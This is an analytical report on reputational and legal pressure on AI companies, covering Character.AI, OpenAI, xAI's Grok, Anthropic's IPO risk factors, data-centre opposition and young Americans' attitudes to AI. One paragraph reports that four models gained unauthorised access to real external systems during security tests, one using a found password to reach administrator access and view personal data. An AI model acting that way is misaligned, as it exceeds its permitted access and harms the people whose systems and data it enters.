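#### What the ban may have cost

Character.AI is a private company and does not publish accounts, so outsiders can't see how much income it lost from the ban. Its main source of revenue is a subscription at $9.99 a month, or about $120 a year. A hypothetical settlement of $10 million would equal a year's payments from about 83,000 teenage subscribers. That is a large number, because teenagers often have no bank card of their own. Giving up their subscriptions could therefore be cheaper than risking one more lawsuit of that size.

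Character.AI would lose more in the long run if teenagers who left did not come back as adults. Jones reports about 184 million website visits a month around the time of the ban, which could serve as a baseline. A later fall would be hard to interpret because, according to Dataconomy, use by minors had already declined after earlier safety measures, and some teenagers will have lied about their age and stayed.

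The legal risk also differed greatly in scale. Google's deal with Character.AI valued the start-up at $2.5 billion, according to Metz. The $530 million that SpaceX set aside is about a fifth of that.

### OpenAI's middle course

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted product than adults. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide. A month later OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use the service and applying stricter settings to accounts it judged to belong to minors. This approach keeps future customers, but it restricts some adults and misses some minors. If a tenth of users were minors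 and the system classified 90% of each group correctly, half of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults, while one minor in ten would still have the adult version. Adults can prove their age to lift the restriction, but some will resent having to do so.

### Separating reputation from the law

Both companies changed their products during a storm of bad publicity, but the people who were angry were not the only ones applying pressure.

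| Change | Publicity | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| X limits Grok's image tool to paying users | Worldwide outcry | Governments threaten or open investigations |
| X stops Grok's account making revealing images of real people | Worldwide outcry | Ofcom opens its case the same week |
| xAI changes the Grok app | Public calls for its removal | Apple privately threatens to remove it |
| X fixes its age checks for pornography | Little or none about this fault | Ofcom points out the fault |
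| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Reports of children's deaths | Lawsuits and a planned Senate bill |

X's age checks are the clearest case of a regulator changing a product without public pressure. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X immediately changed its systems. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

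xAI's own description of its January limits also suggests legal caution. It said it had blocked sexualised images of real people and would stop users from generating such content in places where it was illegal. A company worried mainly about its name would have little reason to draw the line at a border, because an image made legally in one country can cause outrage in another.

xAI's reason for treating X and the Grok app differently is harder to determine. It first restricted the images that everyone could see and left the private ones alone. Either a concern mostly for appearances or legal pressure could explain this, because X was clearly within Ofcom's jurisdiction, while Ofcom determined in February that xAI itself was outside it in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert.

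A company can also be constrained by the reputation of the businesses that enforce rules on it. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, the senators told Apple and Google that inaction would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". They were using Apple's reputation to influence xAI's product. Apple already had the rules, and public anger may have persuaded it to apply them to a famous app. If so, the outcry did change Grok, but only because xAI could not do without Apple's App Store.

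*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents into groups that include corrections, legal action, financial measures and denial. The study relied on one media article per entry and did not test whether the responses worked. A lawsuit and a repaired product can appear in the same entry even if neither caused the other.

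Better evidence would come from a feature that was legal everywhere, broke no app-store rule and had led to no lawsuit or official inquiry. If a company removed such a feature worldwide after bad publicity, while people still used it, reputation would be the most likely cause. Microsoft's changes to Recall came fairly close, but a regulator was already asking questions. If a competitor offered the same feature under the same laws, escaped the publicity and kept the feature, fear of legal action would be a poor explanation for the removal.

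To test why xAI restricts Grok, researchers could ask it to alter photos of consenting adult volunteers in countries where such images are illegal and in countries where they are legal but caused a public outcry. If Grok refused only where the images are illegal, that would suggest xAI was responding to the law. If it also refused where they are legal, that would suggest xAI cared about its reputation, or at least feared that new laws were coming.

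Internal messages would be more direct evidence, because they could show whether managers were discussing lost advertisers and brand surveys, or lawyers' advice and Apple's deadline. Companies seldom publish such messages unless a court makes them. Character.AI's settlements removed one chance to see them at trial, but the lawsuits over Grok's images may still provide another.

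## Anthropic's share sale and what companies tell investors about public hostility

US law requires companies to list the risks they face before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its list on 26 October 2026, warning investors about hostile politicians, its dispute with the Pentagon and the possible end of humanity. Less than four weeks later it completed the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) on record. The warnings suggest that public hostility could be costly to shareholders, while the sale suggests that it does little harm, but both are weaker evidence than they seem.

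### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to people who might buy its shares. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing its filing that it would make the offer "only by means of a prospectus". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the manias of the railway age, after which investors wanted to know what could go wrong with their investments.

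Each danger in the list is a risk factor, and companies have to include the material ones. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the company's shares. Because the test is based on what matters to investors, harm to anyone else counts only if it could also hurt the company, for example through a fine or a lost customer.

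Lawyers list many risks because omitting one can cost far more than including it. If, for example, omitting a warning carries a 1% chance of a $500 million shareholder lawsuit, the expected cost is $5 million, or about 0.006% of what Anthropic's sale raised. The company should include the warning unless doing so would reduce the sale's proceeds by more than that. Other companies' lawyers make the same calculation, so investors have little reason to be alarmed by an ordinary warning.

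The length of a company's list of risk factors is a poor guide to how much danger it faces. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in that of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that few members of the public have heard of, came second in that comparison with 50,400 words. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes that such long lists are common.

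### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

Anthropic's most specific warning about its reputation concerned the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. At the time of the warning, a district court had largely sided with Anthropic, but an appeals panel had upheld the label in a separate ruling.

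The same dispute had made Claude more popular with consumers, so the risk to Anthropic's reputation was mostly among businesses. A company has good legal reasons to describe such a loss in its risk factors, but no such reasons to mention that it also became more popular with consumers.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its values, policy advocacy and executives' statements had drawn "criticism from influential political figures". The company said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It still expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

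Nolan reports that the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also appears among the risks. President Trump had mocked him in September as a "perfect little angel". A chief executive can drive customers away, as Elon Musk did at Tesla, but Anthropic may be less exposed because hardly anyone can see which model an office uses to write its software. Other shareholders could not force Amodei to say less in public, because a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

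In August, CNBC reported that the prospectus would describe the public's dislike of AI and data centres as a key risk. Gizmodo noted that CNBC's sources were anonymous, and Anthropic could still change the text. The passages Politico and Axios quoted in October confirm only part of that report, because they concern political figures and regulators, not the wider public.

Anthropic warned that officials might punish it for its public positions on AI safety and regulation. But many Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and some of them would like Anthropic better for saying so. A risk factor about political backlash is therefore weak evidence that a company expects public distrust of AI to hurt its business.

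### Data centres and the people who live near them

Investors who met Anthropic before the sale seem to have worried more about data centre construction than about boycotts. According to 杨's *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, an account of CNBC's report, they repeatedly asked Krishna Rao, the finance chief, about competition, pressure on profits from open-source models, and what would happen if data centre construction slowed. An AI developer that runs out of computing power has to turn work away, so a slowdown would directly limit its revenue.

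Public opinion has moved sharply against new data centres. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and about a quarter were in favour. In a Heatmap News poll cited in 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026), 75% of respondents opposed one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, when 43% were in favour.

These are stated attitudes, but they can affect a company with far less effort than a boycott takes. A boycott cuts a company's sales by 5% only if customers who account for 5% of sales stop buying and stay away. To block a data centre, opponents may need to persuade only three members of a five-member county board. Some of those who speak at the hearing may use Claude every day and keep paying for it. Tiarsmith (2026), in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk*, reported an Oxford economist's view that the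 biggest threat to Anthropic's ambitions came from zoning boards and town halls, not Washington.

Even delaying a data centre is expensive. Suppose a new one would bring a developer cash worth $20 billion today, after all costs, if it opened on time. Opening a year late would push every payment back by a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the value would fall to $20 billion/1.10, or about $18.2 billion, so the developer would lose about $1.8 billion even if it kept all its customers. The loss would be smaller if it could rent computers elsewhere in the meantime, though opponents who block new data centres also make existing ones more expensive to rent.

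According to TBPN Digest's *anthropic commits to covering data center electricity cost increases* (2026), opposition had delayed or cancelled some $64 billion of data centre projects by February. That total is a poor measure of the money lost, since a project that opens six months late counts in full. The digest also reports that Anthropic took on a more direct cost by promising to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover any electricity price increases they cause, so that local households would not have to. Microsoft had announced a similar programme a month earlier.

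Companies elsewhere in the supply chain have begun to mention the problem too. Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for Issuers* reports that Stratcap Digital Infrastructure told investors "community opposition, litigation or permitting delays" could slow or stop its projects. DPC Holdings, which makes power equipment, warned that permitting and other constraints could reduce demand for its turbines.

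It is less clear that any of this is reputational risk in the strict sense, which depends on what people think of a particular company. People may oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, whoever owns it. In that case the opposition affects all developers, and a better reputation would not spare Anthropic much of it. Researchers could test this by asking randomly chosen residents about the same planned building under different companies' names. If opposition hardly changed with the name, funding the electricity grid would probably win more permits than advertising.

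In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that Anthropic's biggest hurdles were computing power and energy, and that regulation wasn't really a hurdle. But computing power is hard to separate from regulation when a county decides whether a data center can be built.

#### The November 2026 elections

Politicians in both parties had taken up the issue before the elections. In August, Byron Donalds, who had proposed limits on data centres in Florida, won the Republican primary for governor. On the same day, Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, signed an order setting strict standards for data centres.

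November's election results may have increased the pressure. Scott (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays*, reports that the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had each called for a moratorium on new data centres. The claim needs confirming, because the article is very short and appeared in a minor outlet. If it is right, it matters to any developer planning to build in those states. But a candidate's call for a moratorium is still far from becoming law, and the three wins don't show that voters chose these candidates because of it.

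### The largest share sale on record

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and sold about 980 million of them for roughly $81 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by as much as 34% the next day before closing at just over $97. Protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, and the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI.

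The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, published by KSL, that the sale had to overcome fears about growing anti-AI sentiment, a possible regulatory crackdown by the incoming Democratic Congress, and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

The price is the best evidence of whether public hostility deterred buyers. They had had more than three weeks to read the risk factors and knew who had won the elections, yet they paid more than the top of the first price range. Hostility did not deter enough of them to endanger the sale. As with SpaceX, the price may still include a discount for the hostility, because the bankers who chose the range also knew about it.

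The first day's gain of 17% reflects the banks' caution at least as much as the public's mood. Banks usually price a new share below what they expect the market to pay, because a failed sale would embarrass everyone involved. The buyers in the offering made about $13.9 billion on paper in a day (980 million shares at $14.17 each), which is money the sellers gave up. The gain also isn't an abnormal return of the kind an event study measures, because that calculation needs an alpha and beta estimated from past trading, and a new share has no trading history.

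Scarcity may also have helped. OpenAI had put off its own IPO until 2027, so investors who wanted shares in a leading independent developer had little choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an interest in promoting that demand, but the price Anthropic got is consistent with his claim.

#### Why consumers had little influence on the price

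Businesses provide more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so a boycott that removed a quarter of its consumer revenue would lower the total by at most 5%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Growth at that pace would replace the loss in about twelve days. Investors could therefore believe that the public was becoming more hostile and still see no reason to pay less for the shares.

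Anthropic may have lost some business customers over the Pentagon dispute, but it seems to have gained more. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, about two months after the dispute came to a head. The customer complaint that worried investors in the article was about high bills. One finance chief's company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

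Mowshowitz gives similar reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. He blames models that people disliked, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly the time of year. He also mentions a problem with how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, the only one of these reasons that seems to be about trust.

OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does, so if it goes public in 2027, its prospectus and share price should show more clearly how much consumer hostility affects an AI company's value.

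### Safety as part of the brand

Anthropic markets itself as the developer that takes the dangers of AI most seriously, and its legal form reflects this. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. On the day of the IPO, Amodei said he hoped to show that a developer can "make the right choices on safety and still build an incredibly successful company".

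The boycott of ChatGPT, which brought Claude a lasting gain in users, is the best evidence that this brand can win customers. The brand's value with businesses is harder to isolate. A bank that pays for Claude because it leaks less data or makes fewer mistakes is buying a safer product in the everyday sense, and may have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous. If the critics are right, the company's warnings of catastrophe are partly a sales pitch, and their presence in a prospectus is even weaker evidence that it expects to lose money.

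Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, had the opposite complaint about the filing. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Customers may like a supplier that would delay a product for safety, but shareholders would bear the cost of the delay. Mills points to the same conflict, citing Anthropic's admission that its models may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

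A reputation for safety also makes failures more expensive. Suppose two developers have 1,000 customers each. One charges $105 because people consider it safer, and the other charges $100 for an otherwise identical service. If both have the same accident and lose 20 customers, the first also has to cut its price to $100.

| | Revenue before | Revenue after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a reputation for safety | $105,000 | $98,000 | 6.7% |
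| Ordinary developer | $100,000 | $98,000 | 2% |

The first developer loses more than three times as much, but it ends up level with its rival and had the higher price until then. On these numbers, the reputation was worth having. It would be a mistake only if the accident made customers feel deceived and more of them left, which might happen if the company had promised care it did not take. Participants in the AI-washing experiment punished that kind of dishonesty.

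Anthropic has already had a failure that could test this. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself and said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals. Investors knew about this when they paid $83 a share, so they evidently didn't expect the incidents to cause a large loss.

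The brand also creates legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". If a model causes serious harm, a plaintiff can quote the company's predictions to show that it foresaw the danger. Staff can also hold a company to its promises. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's reputation helps it hire people who worry about AI, but it also gives their departures more weight.

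### Warnings across the S&P 500

Anthropic's list is extreme, but most large American companies now warn investors about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025, and to 83% in a later count. Reputational risk was the most common, cited by 38% of companies.

Part of the increase must reflect greater risk, since many more companies used AI in 2025 than in 2023 and could embarrass themselves with it. Some of the rest is probably imitation, because a company that leaves out a warning most of its competitors have published takes a legal risk for no benefit.

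This happened before with warnings about cyberattacks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' early cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after 2011, when guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. A warning that 12% of companies give may help investors pick out the vulnerable ones, but it becomes much less useful when 83% give it, unless its details differ from one company to the next.

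### Do the warnings match what goes wrong?

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the warnings with actual AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. The table shows how often companies disclosed the matching type of risk for the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after the incident.

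| | Disclosed in the next filing | Not disclosed in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two versions of the AI model Claude did most of the sorting. The main version's sorting closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, with scores of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

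The result depends somewhat on how finely one divides the risks. The share of incidents that companies never covered is 50% with 24 types of risk and 42% with seven broad categories, and it is still 26% even if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. The incidents also go back to 2016, and few companies wrote about AI in their filings until after 2023, so some of the gaps must date from years when hardly any companies gave such warnings.

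Companies rarely changed their disclosures after an incident. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not yet disclosed the type of risk involved, and it added that risk to its next filing in only 99 of them, or about 9%. Of all the incidents, 1% led to a revision that mentioned the incident. The study may miss some later additions, because the next filing can be a quarterly report and companies often save larger changes for the annual one. Even so, a company that thought an incident had seriously damaged its reputation would have a strong legal reason to tell investors promptly.

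#### Harms to society

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or to the supply of reliable news.

Two incidents in November 2024 show a gap in what Alphabet told investors. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk its filings had already covered. Changes to its search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a risk that no filing covered before or after. The chatbot incident made Google's product look bad, while the Turkish publishers bore the loss from the search changes and had no easy way to make Alphabet share it.

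Companies rarely have to disclose such harms because materiality depends on the effect on investors. Some reformers want "double materiality", under which a company would also report its effects on other people, even if those effects never cost the company money. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic should publish a separate statement of this kind, and thinks the harms would eventually matter to shareholders too. He has a stake in the idea because he runs a register of AI harms that such statements would draw on, but the 2% figure supports his complaint about what filings leave out.

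Public outrage is one way that harm to society could become expensive for the company that caused it. If companies expected this to happen often, their lawyers would want to warn investors about the harms, since adding a warning takes little effort. Over a third of large companies warn that AI could hurt their reputation, but filings almost never mention damage to democracy or the news, which many people say they fear. Companies seem to expect much less trouble from products that work but make society worse than from products that fail.

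### Where a reputational cost would appear

Investors learn little from a statement about what "could" happen, because a lawyer would include it in any case. Statements in the past tense are more useful. A company can get into legal trouble for describing a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred, so it has a reason to disclose actual harm. SpaceX, for example, disclosed that it had lost access to some markets. Anthropic wrote that its positions "have attracted" political criticism, but it wrote only that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. That suggests any lost sales up to October were small or hard to identify.

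Numbers are better still, because setting up a legal reserve reduces a company's profits, while writing a paragraph of warnings costs it almost nothing. For Anthropic, the most revealing figures would be the contracts that customers cancelled because of the dispute and the cost of data centres that local opposition delayed or pushed to more expensive sites. The data centre costs are especially important because, KSL reports, the company has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. If opposition raised that first year's cost by 1%, Anthropic would pay an extra $700 million, three and a half times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract over which critics were boycotting OpenAI.

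Anthropic now also has a share price. By about May 2027, its shares will have traded long enough for researchers to use an event study to measure how investors react to a scandal at a developer whose main business is AI.

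## Young people who use AI and distrust it

Most of an AI developer's value comes from income it has yet to earn, much of it from people who are now in school or starting work. In the United States, many of these people use AI every week and became much more hostile to it between 2025 and 2026. The effect on AI companies depends on whether young people keep these views as they age and whether people who dislike AI stop using or paying for it.

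### A year of falling enthusiasm

Generation Z (Gen Z) usually means people born between 1997 and 2012. The Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies, commissioned Gallup to survey Americans in this generation in 2025 and 2026. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March for *The AI Paradox* (2026). The March 2025 survey had 3,465 respondents aged 13 to 28, according to Axios' *Gen Z is still anxiously using AI* (2025).

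Gallup asked people how often they used AI in their daily lives. In 2026, 51% used it at least weekly, including 22% who used it daily, while 19% never used it. Weekly use had been 47% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025). The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with Gallup's statements about how AI made them feel.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
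|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | – | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The margin of error was 2.4 percentage points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026, so the margin for a change between the two years is about √(2.4² + 3.6²), or 4.3 points. The four-point rise in weekly use is within that margin. Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) treats the rise as slow growth, but Gallup's own description, "statistically similar", is safer. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are two to three times the margin, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

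### Trust in AI and in the companies behind it

Someone can be angry about AI in general and still trust a particular company with it, so surveys need separate questions about trust. In the 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 27% of American adults had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Gallup reports that among adults aged 18 to 29, this share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

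In 2023, 30% of these young adults thought AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. The share later rose from 36% to 47%, and by 2026 it was eight points above the figure for all adults.

Answers about trust also vary with what the question is about. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a 2025 global survey, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found that people who trusted AI systems still rated AI companies as less trustworthy than traditional corporations. Such people may keep using a chatbot while supporting strict rules for the company that makes it.

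Distrust of AI is also concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries, where Morning Consult (2026) finds almost all of it. Net trust, the share of people who trust AI minus the share who distrust it, averages about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users in a year, and trust rose too.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup and Microsoft surveyed. The United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones; the others were Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

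Comparisons between countries are rough. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people find easy in one country may confuse people in another where fewer have used AI. But the gap between the United States and most of the world is large enough to matter to developers, which sell the same chatbots almost everywhere.

### Countries where young people like AI

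In November 2026 Gallup published a study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, done with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with about 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil.

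Brazilian teenagers also view AI chatbots more favourably than their American and French peers. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* covers nearly 2,850 adolescents. In Brazil, 68% saw a positive impact on young people, compared with 43% in the United States and 39% in France. Seven in ten Brazilian teenagers called chatbots moderately or very important in their daily lives, almost twice the American share.

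Brazilian adults seem less enthusiastic than teenagers. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found in 2025 that roughly half of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, about the same as in the United States. The two surveys used different questions, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but it suggests that teenagers aren't necessarily hostile to AI in countries where many adults worry about it.

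Nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Ipsos BVA conducted the survey for the French privacy regulator and an insurer. Young people confide in friends more readily, since 68% found it easy to discuss problems with them, but confiding in a chatbot still requires a kind of trust that few polls about AI companies would detect.

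The youngest users often worry less than those in their twenties. In Gallup's American survey, 56% of school pupils used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of the pupils and 83% of the adults thought it likely that AI built mainly to speed up tasks would make learning harder. CHC quotes a similar finding from Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, that half of teenagers distrusted the advice of AI companions but younger teenagers were more trusting. Either the next generation of customers will be friendlier to AI, or today's pupils will become warier once they start looking for work.

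### Jobs, learning and creativity

Among young people's reasons for distrusting AI, concern about jobs changed most. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 61% to 73% over two years, when the Pew Research Center asked about the next twenty years. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that a Gallup researcher also linked Gen Z's growing anger to the outlook for entry-level jobs.

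Among employed members of Gen Z, 48% think the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. When asked which work they would trust more, 69% chose work done without AI, 28% chose work done with its help, and almost none chose work done by AI alone. Nearly half of bachelor's students have considered changing their major because of AI, according to California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*.

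Personal experience explains only a small part of the fear. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes a Generation Lab survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, conducted between 29 July and 4 August. Only 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, while 24% said they knew someone who had. Dozens of friends and relatives can know about the same dismissal, so the 24% figure is compatible with a small number of lost jobs.

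Among the same respondents, 48% called the economy poor, and most expected a job search to be difficult. Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, said they were "thumbs-down on everything" and that AI was easy to blame. If he is right, some of their hostility to AI would fade when hiring picks up, whatever AI companies do about their reputations.

Young people's worries about learning and creativity differ from their other worries because they are doubts about the value of the product itself. In Gallup's survey, 42% expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information and 38% expected it to hurt their ability to come up with new ideas. In both cases, fewer expected it to help. Eight in ten thought AI would probably make learning harder, but that figure deserves some caution because Gallup asked about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which can make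 people think of shortcuts.

They are also less convinced that AI saves time. The share who think it can help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who think it can help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. This may be the most worrying result in the survey for a company selling subscriptions, because customers who dislike AI may keep paying for it if it saves them time but have little reason to if it doesn't.

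### Daily users and people who never use AI

Daily users are far more positive about AI than non-users, but most angry young people still use it. In the whole sample, 31% of respondents are angry. Among the 19% who never use AI, 59% are angry, which accounts for about 11 of those 31 percentage points (0.19 × 59 ≈ 11), or a little over a third. Nearly two-thirds of the angry respondents therefore use AI at least occasionally.

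The gap between daily users and non-users may exist because people who already like AI use it more, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Frequent users in the 37-country study also generally trusted AI more to give accurate information, but Gault reports that Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup called the direction of cause "the biggest unanswered question".

The American figures suggest that familiarity alone will not solve the problem. The share of daily users who felt excited about AI fell from 62% to 44% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points. The share who felt angry hardly changed, which suggests that the overall rise in anger came mostly from people who use AI less often. But only about 350 respondents were daily users, so their figures have a margin of error of roughly eight points, and their anger may have risen moderately.

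In Japan, by contrast, use and trust rose together. Perhaps people there had better experiences with AI or less reason to fear for their jobs. An experiment could separate the effect of use on trust from that of enthusiasm by giving a free subscription and some training to randomly chosen people who rarely use AI, then comparing their trust six months later with that of a similar group that received neither.

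### Age, period and cohort effects

A difference between young and old people in a survey can have three kinds of cause. An age effect comes from people's stage of life. For example, students may use chatbots because they have essays to write, and stop when they graduate. A period effect comes from events that influence everyone at the time, such as a wave of redundancies. A cohort effect is a difference between generations that lasts as they grow older, perhaps because of what AI was like when they first encountered it.

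The cause of young people's distrust matters to investors because it affects how long the distrust will last. An age effect would fade as each person grew older but reappear in the next group of twenty-year-olds. A period effect, caused by current events, could reverse as those events change. Only a cohort effect, specific to one generation, would persist among a developer's customers for the rest of their lives.

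One survey cannot separate age from cohort because of simple arithmetic:

age = year − year of birth

In a 2026 survey, everyone aged 20 was born around 2006 and everyone aged 60 around 1966. If the 20-year-olds are angrier, researchers can't tell whether the cause is their age or their birth year. They also can't identify a period effect from this survey alone, because it has no other year to compare with.

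Repeating the survey helps but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose concern about AI rises by one point with each year of age and depends on nothing else. The results would look the same if concern rose by one point with each calendar year and fell by one point with each later year of birth, because age is the calendar year minus the year of birth. Researchers therefore need an outside assumption, such as a limit on how large an effect can plausibly be.

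McClain and Park provide the best American data for this purpose. Pew has asked adults the same question since 2021, and most recently surveyed 3,488 of them from 22 to 28 June 2026. The table shows the share who said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
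| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Many people who were in this age group in both years must have become more worried. Ageing can't explain the rise, because the group always covers the same ages. The arrival of a new generation can't explain it either. Two of the group's twelve birth years changed between the surveys, so about a sixth of its members were new. If nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers would have had to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced (16 ÷ 1/6 = 96).

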